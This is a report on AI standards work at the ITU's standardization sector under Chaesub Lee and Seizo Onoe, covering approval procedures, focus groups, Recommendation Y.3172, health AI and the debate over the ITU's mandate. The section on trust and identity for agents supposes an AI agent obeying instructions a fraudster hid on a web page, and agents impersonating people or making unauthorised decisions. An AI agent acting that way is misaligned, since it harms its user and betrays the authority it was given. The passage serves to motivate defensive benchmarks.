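# AI standards at the ITU under Chaesub Lee and Seizo Onoe

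## What does the ITU's standardization bureau do, and what can its director decide?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies, with 194 member states and headquarters in Geneva. It has three sectors. ITU-R deals with radio spectrum and satellite orbits, ITU-D with networks and skills in developing countries, and ITU-T with technical standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations. Well-known Recommendations cover video compression and telephone numbering. In the past decade ITU-T has also taken up artificial intelligence. Chaesub Lee headed the sector's secretariat from 2015 to 2022, and Seizo Onoe has headed it since January 2023.

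That secretariat is the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB). It serves governments, Sector Members (companies and other organisations), Associates (smaller participants) and universities. The bureau's staff prepare meetings, circulate documents, write reports and put approved texts online. The members do the technical work in standing committees called study groups, each with its own field.

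ITU members oversee the bureau through two meetings, each held every four years. At the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making meeting, governments elect the top officials and set financial limits for the whole organisation. At the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), members decide which study groups exist, who chairs them and what they study. Between assemblies, the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG), a standing committee of members, meets at least once a year to review priorities and working methods.

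### The director's post

Member states elect the director at the Plenipotentiary Conference, along with the Secretary-General, who heads the ITU. They voted on both posts in Doha in November 2026. Doreen Bogdan-Martin won a second four-year term as Secretary-General, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026). Onoe, the only candidate for director, won a second term that runs from January 2027 to December 2030, according to 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026). This term is his last as director because the ITU Convention, a treaty, allows elected officials to be re-elected to the same post only once.

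The Convention also outlines the director's job, and the details are in WTSA Resolution 1, ITU-T's rules of procedure, which ITU (2022) published after the Geneva assembly of March 2022. The New Delhi assembly of 2024 did not change the resolution; the 2022 text is still listed as current in ITU's *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions*.

Much of the director's job is management. The director allocates the bureau's staff and ITU-T's money, within a budget that the ITU Council approves, and estimates what the sector will need until the next assembly. The director also sets the dates and programmes of study group meetings with the agreement of the groups' chairs. Under the working methods in Recommendation A.1, which the ITU has been revising (ITU, 2026), a study group may meet only with the director's approval. If too few contributions come in, the director and the chair can cancel the meeting.

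The director has a say in policy through reporting to the WTSA. At each assembly, the director reports on the sector's work since the last one, may comment on TSAG's proposals for the next four years, and must give any advice on organising study groups that seems necessary. The director may also consult the current chairs about candidates to succeed them, but the assembly makes the appointments. Outside the meetings, the director has a duty to encourage members, especially developing countries, to take part and to promote cooperation with other standards bodies. That duty is the basis for the public side of the job and for partnerships such as AMAS, the forum on media authenticity that ITU shares with the standards bodies IEC and ISO.

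A few of the director's powers are more discretionary. Between assemblies, the director may take "exceptional measures to ensure the efficiency of the work" if existing funding covers them. After consulting the chairs concerned, the director can also decide that a new topic is urgent enough to skip TSAG's review, unless it has policy or regulatory implications. These powers let the director influence how fast work moves and which topics get attention. A director who wants more work on AI can find staff time for it, convene the people who might propose it and argue for it at the assembly.

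The director's job does not include writing or adopting standards, and the director has no vote or veto at any step in the approval procedures. The director announces that a draft is up for approval, collects the replies and notifies members of the result. The bureau can correct obvious slips in an approved text, but only with the study group chair's agreement. If a government complains that a Recommendation harms it, the director must pass the complaint to the study group and cannot rule on it.

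### From a contribution to a draft

Work starts with a contribution, a written document in which a member reports results, comments on a text or proposes something new. Chairs may invite outside experts to a study group meeting. The experts can present papers and join the discussion but take no part in decisions.

A contribution has to fit under a Question, the ITU's term for an area of study. WTSA approves the main list of Questions every four years. Between assemblies, study groups can add to it if the governments and Sector Members present reach consensus and some of them, normally at least four, commit to support the work with texts, editors or meeting venues. TSAG then reviews the proposal. If a new Question involves policy or regulation, the director must also consult the member states, which have two months to answer. The Question passes if 70 per cent of the replies are favourable,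 or if nobody replies.

Within a Question, the study group opens a work item for each document it plans to produce, with a title, a scope, an editor and a target date. In a contribution to the 2022 assembly, published by ITU, members who wanted a stricter rule for opening work items argued that an item could enter the programme on its author's proposal alone. A later contribution to TSAG, also on ITU's site, confirms that the 2019 edition of A.1 had no provision on supporting members. The revision that TSAG considered in January 2026 would require support from at least two members, each of which must nominate experts to work on the item. An earlier wording required support from two different countries, but under the January text two companies from the same country would be enough.

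An expert called a rapporteur leads the study of each Question, and an editor assembles the text. Rapporteurs should normally base a new draft on written contributions from members, so a subject does not advance if nobody submits anything, even if the bureau supports it. Under the January 2026 revision, a study group would normally mark a work item as discontinued after 18 months without a contribution. If a rapporteur finds no clear need for a standard, the study ends with a short report saying so.

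### Focus groups

ITU-T has temporary bodies called focus groups, which do preparatory work when a topic is too new, or its experts too scattered, for a study group to start drafting immediately. Much of the AI activity during Lee's tenure took place in focus groups.

According to ITU's guidance, any ITU-T member can request a focus group. A study group decides if the topic lies wholly within its mandate, and TSAG decides if the topic cuts across several. Recommendation A.7, reproduced in ITU's *Report of the third meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2024), requires at least four members from different countries to commit to active support. The subject needs broad industry interest, and no existing group should already be working on it. In urgent cases a chair can set up a group between meetings, but only for technical issues and only after members have had four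 weeks to comment. Chairs must keep the director informed throughout, and the director helps announce the new group, but the rules do not give the director the power to create one.

Participation in a focus group is much wider than in a study group. Any individual from an ITU member country who is willing to contribute can join, even if their employer doesn't pay for membership. But only members may join a focus group whose work affects ITU-T's own strategy or structure. The chair must come from a member state or a Sector Member. A focus group typically has nine to twelve months to finish, and only its parent group, which is either a study group or TSAG, can extend the deadline.

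Focus groups produce terminology, collections of use cases, surveys of missing standards and sometimes a text already formatted like a Recommendation. Participants approve these reports by consensus and send them to the parent group. The reports are not yet standards, because many of the participants may not be ITU members and the membership has not yet been consulted. A report becomes a Recommendation only if a study group takes it up, redrafts it as needed and puts it through the same approval process as any other draft.

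That redrafting can be substantial. In the summary of the August 2024 edition of A.7, ITU (2024) concedes that many focus groups lacked experience in writing specifications and that study groups often had to rework what they delivered. An appendix to A.7 therefore recommends training participants and sharing drafts earlier. It also suggests that the parent group count how many approved Recommendations drew on a focus group's work. That count is useful for judging focus groups because the number of reports they produce is little indication of how often Recommendations draw on their work.

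### Approval

A finished draft can go through one of two approval processes. Technical texts normally go through the alternative approval process, set out in Recommendation A.8. Drafts with policy or regulatory implications, such as charging rules and numbering plans, go through the traditional approval process in Resolution 1, under which governments must give their consent. Drafts of doubtful scope also go through the traditional process. The study group can move a draft from one process to the other by consensus, and if consensus fails, member states can vote on the choice. A Recommendation has the same status under either process.

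Under the alternative process, silence largely counts as approval. The steps below follow the revised text of A.8 in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023). The revision tidied the rules without changing the process, and ITU (2024) lists the edition approved in January 2024 as in force.

1. The study group, or one of its working parties, agrees that the draft is mature. The ITU calls this "consent".
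2. The director announces a last call of four weeks. Any member state or Sector Member may object, giving reasons and suggesting changes.
3. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation when the four weeks end.
4. If there are substantive comments, experts try to resolve them. The chair, in consultation with the bureau, then chooses between a further review of three weeks and a decision at the next study group meeting.
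5. A draft that still attracts comments after the further review also goes to a meeting.

Participants at the meeting try to reach a decision that nobody opposes, and a company's objection counts at this stage. If the objection persists, the draft still passes unless more than one of the member states present opposes it after consulting its own Sector Members. A company that wants to stop a text at the end therefore needs two governments to oppose it. A single government can take a draft out of the alternative process by declaring, while members are debating changes to it, that the text has policy or regulatory implications.

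Governments have far more control under the traditional process. Once a study group has judged a draft mature, or "determined", the director writes to all member states at least three months before the meeting that will decide on it. Only governments may reply. The study group can go ahead if at least 70 per cent of the replies support doing so, or if there are none. Because only replies are counted, 14 in favour out of 20 would be enough, even though the ITU has 194 member states. At the meeting, any government delegation present can block the decision by opposing it. A delegation with milder doubts can abstain, attach a reservation to the published text or ask for up to four more weeks to consider its position. If the delegations cannot agree, the study group can refer the draft to WTSA.

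For example, TSAG determined the revision of A.1 itself on 30 January 2026, according to ITU's work programme. It then told the study groups, in a note published by ITU (2026), that the formal consultation of governments would follow.

The choice of approval route could matter a good deal for AI standards. A file format for labelling synthetic video looks technical, and might be approved a month after its last call opens. But a government that sees the same draft as a rule about online content has grounds to ask for the slower route, where it could block approval alone by opposing the draft at the meeting.

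### What a Recommendation binds anyone to do

Approval of a Recommendation creates no general duty to comply with it. In a notice at the front of its Recommendations, the ITU describes compliance as voluntary, but adds that a text may contain provisions that anyone claiming to comply must meet. A manufacturer can ignore a Recommendation, implement part of it or follow a rival standard from another body. When manufacturers comply, it is usually because their equipment has to work with other suppliers' equipment and buyers ask for compliance.

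Procurement can turn that preference into an obligation. If a ministry or telephone operator cites a Recommendation in a tender, the contract requires the winning bidder to deliver equipment that conforms to it. This duty binds only the parties to the contract. A legislature or regulator can go further by making conformity a condition for selling a device or running a service in the country. Under World Trade Organization rules, members that regulate products must generally base their regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and suit the purpose. The International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border services, also refer to some Recommendations.

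Following a standard may also cost money if it requires patented technology. Participants should tell the director early about any patent an implementer would need, and the bureau passes that information on to members. The ITU takes no position on whether a patent claim is valid, and it advises implementers to check its patent database.

Neither Resolution 1 nor the procedures in A.7 and A.8 require a company or government to report whether it uses a Recommendation. The ITU can therefore count the Recommendations its members have approved far more easily than those in use. Evidence of use has to come from other sources, such as laws, tenders or product specifications.

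## What AI work did ITU-T do under Chaesub Lee, 2015–2022?

Chaesub Lee became director in January 2015 after almost three decades in Korean telecommunications and on ITU committees. He joined the operator Korea Telecom in 1986 as a network planner and directed its broadband development from 1995 to 2004. He then worked as a consultant at two research institutes, ETRI and KAIST, according to *Candidate for Director of ITU Telecommunication Standardization Bureau*, the Republic of Korea's brochure for his 2018 election campaign. He first took part in the ITU as a Korean delegate in 1987. In Study Group 13, which covers future networks, he was an editor, then a rapporteur, a vice-chair and, from 2009 to 2014, the chair. He also chaired a focus group on next-generation networks in 2004 and 2005.

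Lee won his first election, in Busan in October 2014, with 87 of 169 votes, two more than he needed. Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia had 50 and Ahmet Erdinç Çavuşoğlu of Turkey had 32, according to ITU's published results. In Dubai four years later, Lee won 174 votes with 179 countries voting, and ITU (2018) listed no other candidate. Having reached the two-term limit, he stood for Deputy Secretary-General in 2022 (ITU News Magazine, *Candidate for the post of ITU Deputy Secretary-General*, 2022) but did not win.

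### The AI for Good summits and Lee's plans

ITU-T members took up AI before the bureau began to promote it. According to the ITU, a Study Group 13 Question on cloud computing and big data has mentioned AI since November 2016. The first AI for Good Global Summit followed in June 2017. The ITU organises the summits with other UN agencies, the Association for Computing Machinery and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions.

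In *A global dialogue on AI's potential for good*, an ITU News interview from before the 2018 summit, Lee said the ITU had started the summit series because AI experts did not want only specialists to discuss AI's effects on society. The 2018 summit was meant to be more practical. Teams would propose AI projects in areas such as healthcare and smart cities, and mentors from government, industry, universities and civil society would judge whether the projects were feasible and could grow.

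The AI for Good summit cannot adopt standards, but people who meet there can go on to propose them. In the 2020 ITU News interview *International standards for an AI enabled future*, Lee said that discussions at AI for Good had motivated two focus groups, one on health and one on driving. This is the clearest link between an event the bureau promoted and work that members then took on.

AI was still a minor part of the record Lee ran on for re-election. His campaign brochure cited 617 Recommendations approved between 2015 and 2017 and highlighted subjects such as broadband, cloud computing and video compression. AI appeared only under new initiatives, including the summit and a programme of debates called Smart ABC, for "Artificial Intelligence, Banking and Cities".

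In the 2018 interview, Lee expected data management to be ITU-T's main contribution to AI in the near term, because developers struggled to find enough good data for training. A focus group on data processing was already at work. But his 2020 list of AI standards included only one Recommendation on handling data for machine learning. Most of the others dealt with running networks or judging the quality of calls and video. Another described a system that uses AI to reduce the energy needed to cool data centres.

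Lee also wanted ITU-T to work with more industries. In his campaign interview, ITU News Magazine's *Candidate for the post of Director of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Bureau* (2018), he proposed inviting new expert groups to become members. He explained why a year later in ITU News' *If AI will turbocharge healthcare, technical standards will be key*, arguing that industries such as healthcare, transport, energy and agriculture were coming to depend on the same technologies and so needed common standards. He thought the ITU could help telecommunications companies build trust with these new partners, as it had long done within their own industry.

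### The AI focus groups

Focus groups suited that aim because doctors, carmakers and farming experts could take part without joining the ITU. ITU-T members created seven focus groups on AI during Lee's two terms. A few of the texts in the table are supplements, which accompany Recommendations but contain no requirements.

| Focus group | Parent | Dates and results |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for future networks including 5G | Study Group 13 | Set up in November 2017 and active from January 2018 to July 2020. Ten specifications, most of which led to Recommendations, starting with Y.3172 |
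| AI for health | Study Group 16 | Set up in July 2018 and closed on 30 September 2023. 36 deliverables on ethics, regulation, technology and clinical evaluation |
| Environmental efficiency for AI and other emerging technologies | Study Group 5 | At work in 2020 on best practices and on a framework for assessing the environmental effects of new technologies |
| AI for autonomous and assisted driving | Study Group 16 | At work in 2020 on ways to monitor and assess how AI "drivers" behave |
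| Autonomous networks | Study Group 13 | ITU-T published use cases on this subject as Supplement 71 in July 2022 |
| AI for natural disaster management | Study Group 2 | Worked with the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme |
| AI and the Internet of things for digital agriculture | Study Group 20 | ITU-T published two supplements on this subject, 82 and 83, in July 2024, after Lee had left |

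The dates for the first two groups come from ITU's *Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G* and *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*.

### From a focus group to Recommendation Y.3172

The machine-learning group had the most direct path to a standard. Mobile operators wanted to use machine learning to predict traffic, find faults and save energy, but the data they needed was scattered across equipment from different suppliers. The group set out to define a common structure for collecting that data, running a model on it and acting on the result. It described the structure in an ITU specification, *Unified architecture for machine learning in 5G and future networks* (January 2019).

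At the centre of the structure is a pipeline, a chain of functions that can sit in different parts of a network. The specification illustrates it with mobility pattern prediction, in which an operator tries to forecast how users will move. In that case the pipeline would work roughly as follows:

1. Several sources supply data. Radio equipment measures the signal, which gives the user's direction from the base station, and another part of the network supplies the user's pattern of data use.
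2. A collector gathers the data. It can also configure a source, for example by instructing a phone to send particular measurements.
3. A pre-processor cleans and combines the data.
4. A model uses the data to predict the user's movements.
5. A policy function applies the operator's safety rules to the model's output. An operator might allow major changes only at night or when traffic is low.
6. A distributor sends the result to the parts of the network that should act on it.
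7. Each of those parts, called a sink, takes the action. A phone might change how often it measures the signal.

An operator starts a pipeline by writing an "intent", which describes the task without specifying the technology used to carry it out. The intent lists the data sources, the available models, the parts of the network to act on and any time limits. Software called the machine learning function orchestrator then chooses a model, decides where each function should run and connects them. It also monitors the model and should replace it if performance falls below a set threshold.

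Where a model runs matters because some tasks must be done very quickly. The network has 50 to 100 microseconds to steer a radio beam towards a phone, so the model has to run close to the antenna. Detecting gaps in coverage can take minutes or days, so that model can run in a central data centre. Phones have little spare computing power, and in the specification's example for a 5G network they supply data but do not run the model.

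The third main element is the sandbox, a separate environment where operators train and test models before using them on live traffic. For mobility prediction, an operator could feed simulated journeys to the model and check whether acting on its forecasts would improve service or cause dropped calls. Study Group 13 explained in ITU's *Deliverables of Focus Group ML5G* (2020) that the sandbox was needed because operators feared machine learning would behave unexpectedly in a live network, since the models are complex, the training data is incomplete and some methods learn by trial and error.

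Study Group 13 consented to the draft before the focus group had finished its work. It did so on 14 March 2019 at a meeting in Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, according to IEEE ComSoc's *ITU-T SG13 Non Radio Hot Topics and Recommendations related to IMT 2020/5G*. ITU-T approved it on 22 June under the alternative process, according to ITU's *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020* (2019). (IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G.) The standard was approved about 19 months after the focus group was created.

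Leo Lehmann, the study group's chair, said in ITU News' *New ITU standard to introduce Machine Learning into 5G networks* that the standard was the first focus group text a study group had approved while the focus group was still running. He credited careful planning and experts who took part in both groups.

Y.3172 gives suppliers a shared vocabulary and an outline of the parts. It does not provide a model, and it left for later much of the detail needed to make different suppliers' products work together. The focus group's specification listed the language for writing intents for further study. The orchestrator, which is central to the design, had no Recommendation of its own until 13 September 2024, according to ITU's *Architectural Framework for Machine learning function orchestrator in future networks including IMT-2020* (2024).

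When the focus group closed in July 2020, ITU-T had published four of its ten specifications, three as Recommendations and one as a supplement of use cases. The Recommendations were Y.3172, one on data handling, and one on rating how "intelligent" a network is, which was meant to help operators compare suppliers. Study Group 13 took up most of the other specifications later. ITU (2021) published a Recommendation on putting trained models into service, and in July 2022 the study group consented to one on the sandbox. ITU's *Architectural framework for ML sandbox in future networks including IMT-2020* (2022) contains the draft. Another Recommendation, published that September, deals with managing network slices, the virtual networks that share the same equipment.

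Researchers began working with the design early. *A Flexible Machine Learning-Aware Architecture for Future WLANs* (2019) adapts it to Wi-Fi, and *Usage of Network Simulators in Machine-Learning-Assisted 5G/6G Networks* (2020) explains how a network simulator could serve as the sandbox. *Towards autonomic orchestration of machine learning pipelines in future networks* (2021) describes a system based on the ITU framework. These papers are good evidence that engineers found the design usable, but not that operators deployed it.

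The bureau's own contribution was mostly promotion. In 2020 it ran a competition, the ITU AI/ML in 5G Challenge, on applying the architecture to 5G networks. Several hundred professionals and students had signed up by August.

### AI for health

Study Group 16, which covers multimedia, created the health group in Ljubljana in July 2018 as a partnership with the World Health Organization (WHO). Its founders had the more ambitious goal of creating a standard way to test AI systems that diagnose disease, sort patients by urgency or advise on treatment.

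The plan was for developers to submit these systems to an assessment platform, which would benchmark them on medical cases the developers had never seen. Using undisclosed cases matters because a system can score well on published ones simply by having trained on them. In his 2019 article, Lee suggested that the results could help regulators decide whether an algorithm was accurate enough for clinical use.

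Experts formed 24 topic groups, each on a particular health problem. Rose Nakasi of Makerere University in Uganda led the document on malaria detection, for example, and other groups covered tuberculosis, snakebite, dentistry and falls among the elderly. Each group was to describe its medical task and how to evaluate AI for it. Separate working groups dealt with questions common to all topics, such as ethics and regulation.

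By the end, the group had produced a good deal of guidance but had set aside central parts of the testing plan. ITU's *Updated list of FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023) shows 51 planned documents as of early September 2023, 19 of them archived. The archived documents include those on the assessment platform and the evaluation process, as well as nine of the 24 topic descriptions. The other 15 topic descriptions were going through online approval.

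The approved texts included guidance on ethics and on regulation, both edited by WHO staff, and documents on technical testing and clinical evaluation. Members had also agreed a specification for the life cycle of medical AI software and a guide to labelling data. Manufacturers and regulators could use these without a central testing service. The dental group went furthest beyond its original task, producing a checklist for research papers and a curriculum for teaching dentists about AI.

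Volunteers in the group's Open Code Initiative built software components for the platform, intending them to be free for anyone to use, and the project continued under the group's successor. But to run a test service, someone also has to obtain medical data from many countries, keep it secret, pay for computing and replace test cases as medicine changes. The focus group depended on volunteers and two grants, according to its final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. Those resources were limited for a permanent service, which probably helps explain why the guidance got further than the platform.

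On 5 July 2023 the ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* cites the need for a lasting institution as the reason. The new body's purpose goes beyond testing and includes helping countries put health AI into use. The initiative's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting* records nearly 400 participants from 42 countries at the first meeting, in Riyadh that autumn. The group met again in Singapore in March 2025.

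### The dispute over facial recognition

The most criticized work under Lee came from company proposals to study groups. In December 2019 the Financial Times, using leaked documents, reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU-T standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Study Group 16, the health group's parent, was responsible for ITU-T's work on visual surveillance.

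The main worry was about developing countries, many of which have few standards experts of their own and tend to adopt ITU standards as national policy. Chinese companies were already selling surveillance equipment in several of them. If a Recommendation matches the features of one company's cameras and a ministry cites it in a tender, that company has an advantage in the bidding. Human rights lawyers also objected that some drafts went beyond technical specifications into policy.

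Human rights groups that were not ITU members had no say in the last call on such drafts, but Western governments and companies did, and could have opposed the drafts or offered their own. The leaked documents were proposals, so they are better evidence of who was writing the texts than of what ITU-T adopted. As director, Lee could not block the proposals.

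## What has ITU-T done on AI under Seizo Onoe since 2023?

Seizo Onoe became director in January 2023 after 40 years with the Japanese telecommunications group NTT. He studied electronics at Kyoto University, joined NTT in 1982, and moved to its mobile subsidiary NTT Docomo when it started in 1992. He took charge of Docomo's radio network development in 2002 and became its chief technology officer in 2012, according to the papers Bogdan-Martin circulated in *Candidacy for the Post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)* (2025). From 2021 he was NTT's chief standardization strategy officer. Unlike Lee, who had risen through ITU-T's own committees, Onoe had held his earlier posts in industry bodies. He chaired the standards assembly of Japan's radio industry association and sat on the board of the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, 日本時事新聞 reported.

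Japan nominated Onoe in August 2021, according to NTT (2025). He won the election in Bucharest on 30 September 2022 in the first round, with 93 votes. ITU's *Elecciones* lists 65 votes for Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia and 21 for Thomas Zielke of Germany. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported 179 valid votes in *国際電気通信連合（ITU）電気通信標準化局長選挙* (2022), so Onoe had three more than he needed. Jamoussi, who had also lost to Lee in 2014, was a senior official in ITU-T's secretariat. Zielke worked on digital policy at the German economics ministry.

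The ITU announced Onoe's unopposed re-election on 13 November 2026, the day of the vote, and the Japanese ministry followed on 14 November. 日本時事新聞 noted that neither announcement gave his vote count.

### What Onoe wants from standards

In *国際標準化の動向* (2026), a lecture he gave in December 2025, Onoe argued that a standard's value comes when companies build it into products and people use them, and that agreeing on it has no value in itself. A bigger market lowers costs, competition between suppliers lowers prices, and more people can then afford the service. His favourite example is the mobile phone. Countries had incompatible systems in the first generation, but by the fourth the industry had settled on one standard, LTE, and phones had become much more affordable.

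This is one reason he has courted companies. ITU-T already held roundtables for chief executives and technology officers, but many companies sent more junior staff. Onoe required top executives to attend, and says companies now ask to join. The German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz offered to host the 2025 meeting in Munich. According to his candidacy papers, more than 30 executives attended. This is evidence that companies are interested, but not that they are submitting more drafts.

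Onoe plays down talk of machines conquering the world and points to the harm AI is already doing, above all through deepfakes and false information. He regards AMAS as a good example of how standards can help govern AI. He also counts more than 400 AI-related standards, although by his own reasoning the number means little unless people use the standards.

The bureau started AI for Good, but Onoe now describes it as a programme of the whole ITU, with the Secretary-General taking a leading part in debates on AI governance. The 2025 summit drew more than 11,000 people.

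### The New Delhi assembly

ITU-T's members agreed eight new resolutions and revised 44 others at their assembly in New Delhi from 15 to 24 October 2024. One of the new ones, *Resolution 101* (2024), deals with AI "in support of" telecommunications and information technology. It instructs the study groups to keep applying AI within their existing mandates and to update AI-related Recommendations as the technology changes. Its examples include network management, energy use, reliability and security.

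Onoe's instructions as director are modest. He must help members share information about ITU-T's AI work, with particular attention to developing countries. With the ITU's other leaders, he must also support AI for Good, look for ways to work with other organisations and offer technical guidance.

Some governments had wanted much more. In APT's *New Res (AI)*, the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, a regional organisation of governments, proposed a resolution on standards "to ensure" AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications. The lead contact was from China, and other contacts were from India, Malaysia and Iran. According to DNSRF's *WTSA-24*, a blog post from the DNS Research Federation, negotiators blocked attempts to instruct ITU-T to work on AI safety and trustworthiness. They also resisted creating an AI working group under the ITU Council, which oversees the ITU between plenipotentiary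 conferences.

The preamble to Resolution 101 mentions trustworthiness, but the resolution gives no instruction to act on it. The ITU nevertheless told the press, in *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024), that the assembly had made "responsible, safe, and inclusive AI" a priority. That description is broader than what members instructed the study groups to do.

The assembly also merged Study Group 9, on cable television, with Study Group 16, on multimedia, to form Study Group 21. Onoe called the merger a very big change. It reduced the number of study groups to ten, from the 11 that had existed since 2009. Study Group 21 covers multimedia, content delivery and cable television, so it has taken over the field where the dispute about facial recognition arose.

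### Which study groups handle AI

Study Group 13 handles AI in networks, Study Group 21 AI in multimedia, and Study Group 17 AI security. Other groups apply AI in their own fields. The table draws on the Secretary-General's summary of AI work in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (30 March 2026).

| Study group | AI work |
|---|---|
| 13, future networks | Balancing traffic, assuring service quality, communication between AI agents, and a framework for benchmarking generative AI in telecommunications |
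| 17, security | Threats to AI agents, ways to establish trust in them and management of their identities |
| 21, multimedia | JPEG AI, an image compression system based on machine learning, developed with ISO and IEC; a standard on embodied AI |
| 2, network operation | Toolkits for adding AI to networks and their management |
| 5, environment | A standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems |
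| 11, signalling and testing | AI tools for testing and optimising networks, and a standard on monitoring machine learning |
| 12, service quality | Models that predict the quality of calls and connections |
| 20, smart cities | AI for cities and communities |

By then the ITU counted more than 470 AI "standards and related publications", including texts still in development, so not all of them are approved Recommendations. Study Group 21 alone has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, according to the same report.

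### Focus groups on networks, robots and cities

Members have continued to use focus groups for newer subjects. The group on AI-native networks complements the work of Study Group 13. Engineers build AI into the design of these networks from the start, whereas Recommendation Y.3172, the main result of Lee's first AI focus group, describes how to connect a machine-learning pipeline to a network.

A second focus group, under Study Group 21, deals with multimedia and embodied AI, which is AI in robots and other machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. Robots depend on cameras, microphones and video, which helps explain why a multimedia committee took up the subject. Another focus group works on AI for smart cities, which Study Group 20 also covers.

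*New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (Davison, 2026) reports that all three groups were still active in July 2026. The Secretary-General's March report mentions the groups on networks and embodied AI but lists no finished deliverables from either. It attributes the new standard on embodied AI to the study group.

Separately, the ITU runs four "global initiatives" on AI, for health, food systems, natural hazards and virtual worlds. The first three continue work on subjects that focus groups explored under Lee. The ITU describes all four as work that comes before standardization.

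### Trust and identity for AI agents

The ITU launched its newest focus group, the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 9 July 2026. It deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision. As Constantin explained in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026), an agent that can act for its user can also impersonate people or make decisions nobody authorised. Many organisations do not know how many agents they are running or what each one may do.

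Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi chair the group, which reports to Study Group 17. Banifatemi distinguishes identity, which establishes who is acting, from trustworthiness, which concerns how that actor is likely to behave.

A payment shows why the two problems are separate. Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy a train ticket for no more than €80. The agent contacts the railway's own sales agent, chooses a ticket and asks her bank to pay. The bank has to verify that the request comes from her agent and that she authorized the spending. Her agent has to verify that it is dealing with the railway and not an impostor. Digital credentials could provide this proof if each side can check who issued them, what they permit and whether they are still valid.

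The payment could still be a mistake even if every credential is genuine. The agent might book the wrong day, or obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden on a web page and buy an overpriced ticket from a reseller. To judge that risk, the bank would need evidence of how the agent behaves, including when someone tries to trick it. The bank would also need to identify the agent, because otherwise it could not tell a well-tested agent from a fraudulent copy.

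The group plans six deliverables, and each would have something to settle in this example:

| Planned deliverable | What it might settle for the ticket purchase |
|---|---|
| Common terms and definitions | Whether an "authorised" payment is one she approved herself or any payment within her budget |
| Reference architectures for identity, trust, agent discovery and interoperability | How her agent finds the railway's genuine agent, and which checks fall to the bank, the railway and the agent's provider |
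| Trust frameworks and models for assurance over an agent's lifetime | Who vouches for the agent, and whether that assurance still holds after an update |
| Ways to make digital identities and credentials work together | Whether a bank in one country can check a credential from another |
| Security criteria and benchmarks for continuous assessment | How well the agent must resist fraudulent instructions to keep its access to payments |
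| A standardization roadmap | Which organisation should write each missing standard |

The benchmarks may be the hardest part. A bank can check a credential instantly, but a test can cover only some of the situations an agent will meet, and the agent's behaviour may change when its developer replaces the model. The group also wants people to keep meaningful control over financial transactions. For the ticket, that could mean deciding when the agent must stop and ask. An agent that asks about every purchase saves her little time, but if it never asks, she may learn of a mistake only after paying. A technical standard could require a record of what she authorised, but laws and contracts would still determine who bears the loss.

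The group planned to meet first in Paris in November 2026 and then in Geneva in January 2027. It is unclear whether the Paris meeting took place. If the group takes the usual nine to twelve months from that meeting, its reports would reach Study Group 17 in the second half of 2027. Study Group 17 is already doing its own work on the identity of AI agents, so it does not have to wait for the reports.

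### The standards database and the Seoul summit

Several organisations write AI standards, so companies and regulators can struggle to find the ones they need. To help, the World Standards Cooperation has created an AI standards exchange database. According to ITU, it lists more than 800 standards and technical publications from ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE. Regulators can search it for an existing standard before asking for a new one.

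The three partners also organise an annual International AI Standards Summit, first held in New Delhi during the 2024 assembly and then in Seoul in December 2025. The Seoul summit adopted the Seoul Statement on the development of international AI standards. The statement is a political declaration, not a Recommendation, so it contains no specifications for manufacturers. Its influence depends on whether the three organisations follow it in their committees.

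### How far should the ITU's AI mandate reach?

The dispute over AI grew out of an older one about the Internet. The ITU Constitution, a treaty, sets the agency's scope, but since 1998 the ITU has expanded its work on information technology and the Internet. Some governments want it to go further, while others prefer to leave Internet standards to bodies led by engineers and companies.

Developing countries' needs are a large part of the case for a wider ITU role in AI. Egypt proposed an AI resolution for the ITU's development sector, committing it to technical assistance and training. Other regional groups raised concerns, but Egypt secured consensus, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. A government with few specialists may find it easier to follow AI standards in an organisation where it already has a vote than in several industry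 bodies.

There is also a technical argument for something like the Asia-Pacific proposal. If an operator lets AI manage its network, a faulty model could cut off calls, so standards for reliable networks need to address how that model behaves. The argument is weaker for AI that only uses the network, as almost all software now does.

Opponents worry about duplication and government control. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation and ITU-T member, supports AI studies that stay within the ITU's technical remit and do not repeat work done elsewhere, according to its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). If two bodies write competing standards, manufacturers may have to choose one or pay to support both. ISO and IEC cover many industries, which makes them better suited to general AI standards than a telecommunications agency.

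The Internet Society also favours bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, where anyone can take part and read the standards for free. At a plenipotentiary conference, by contrast, only governments vote and companies attend as observers. Before the Doha conference, the European Union took a line on governance similar to the Internet Society's. In the Council of the EU's *Proponowane podejście UE w związku z konferencją pełnomocników Międzynarodowego Związku Telekomunikacyjnego 2026* (2026), ministers called for defending a model based on human rights, with a role for many kinds of participants.

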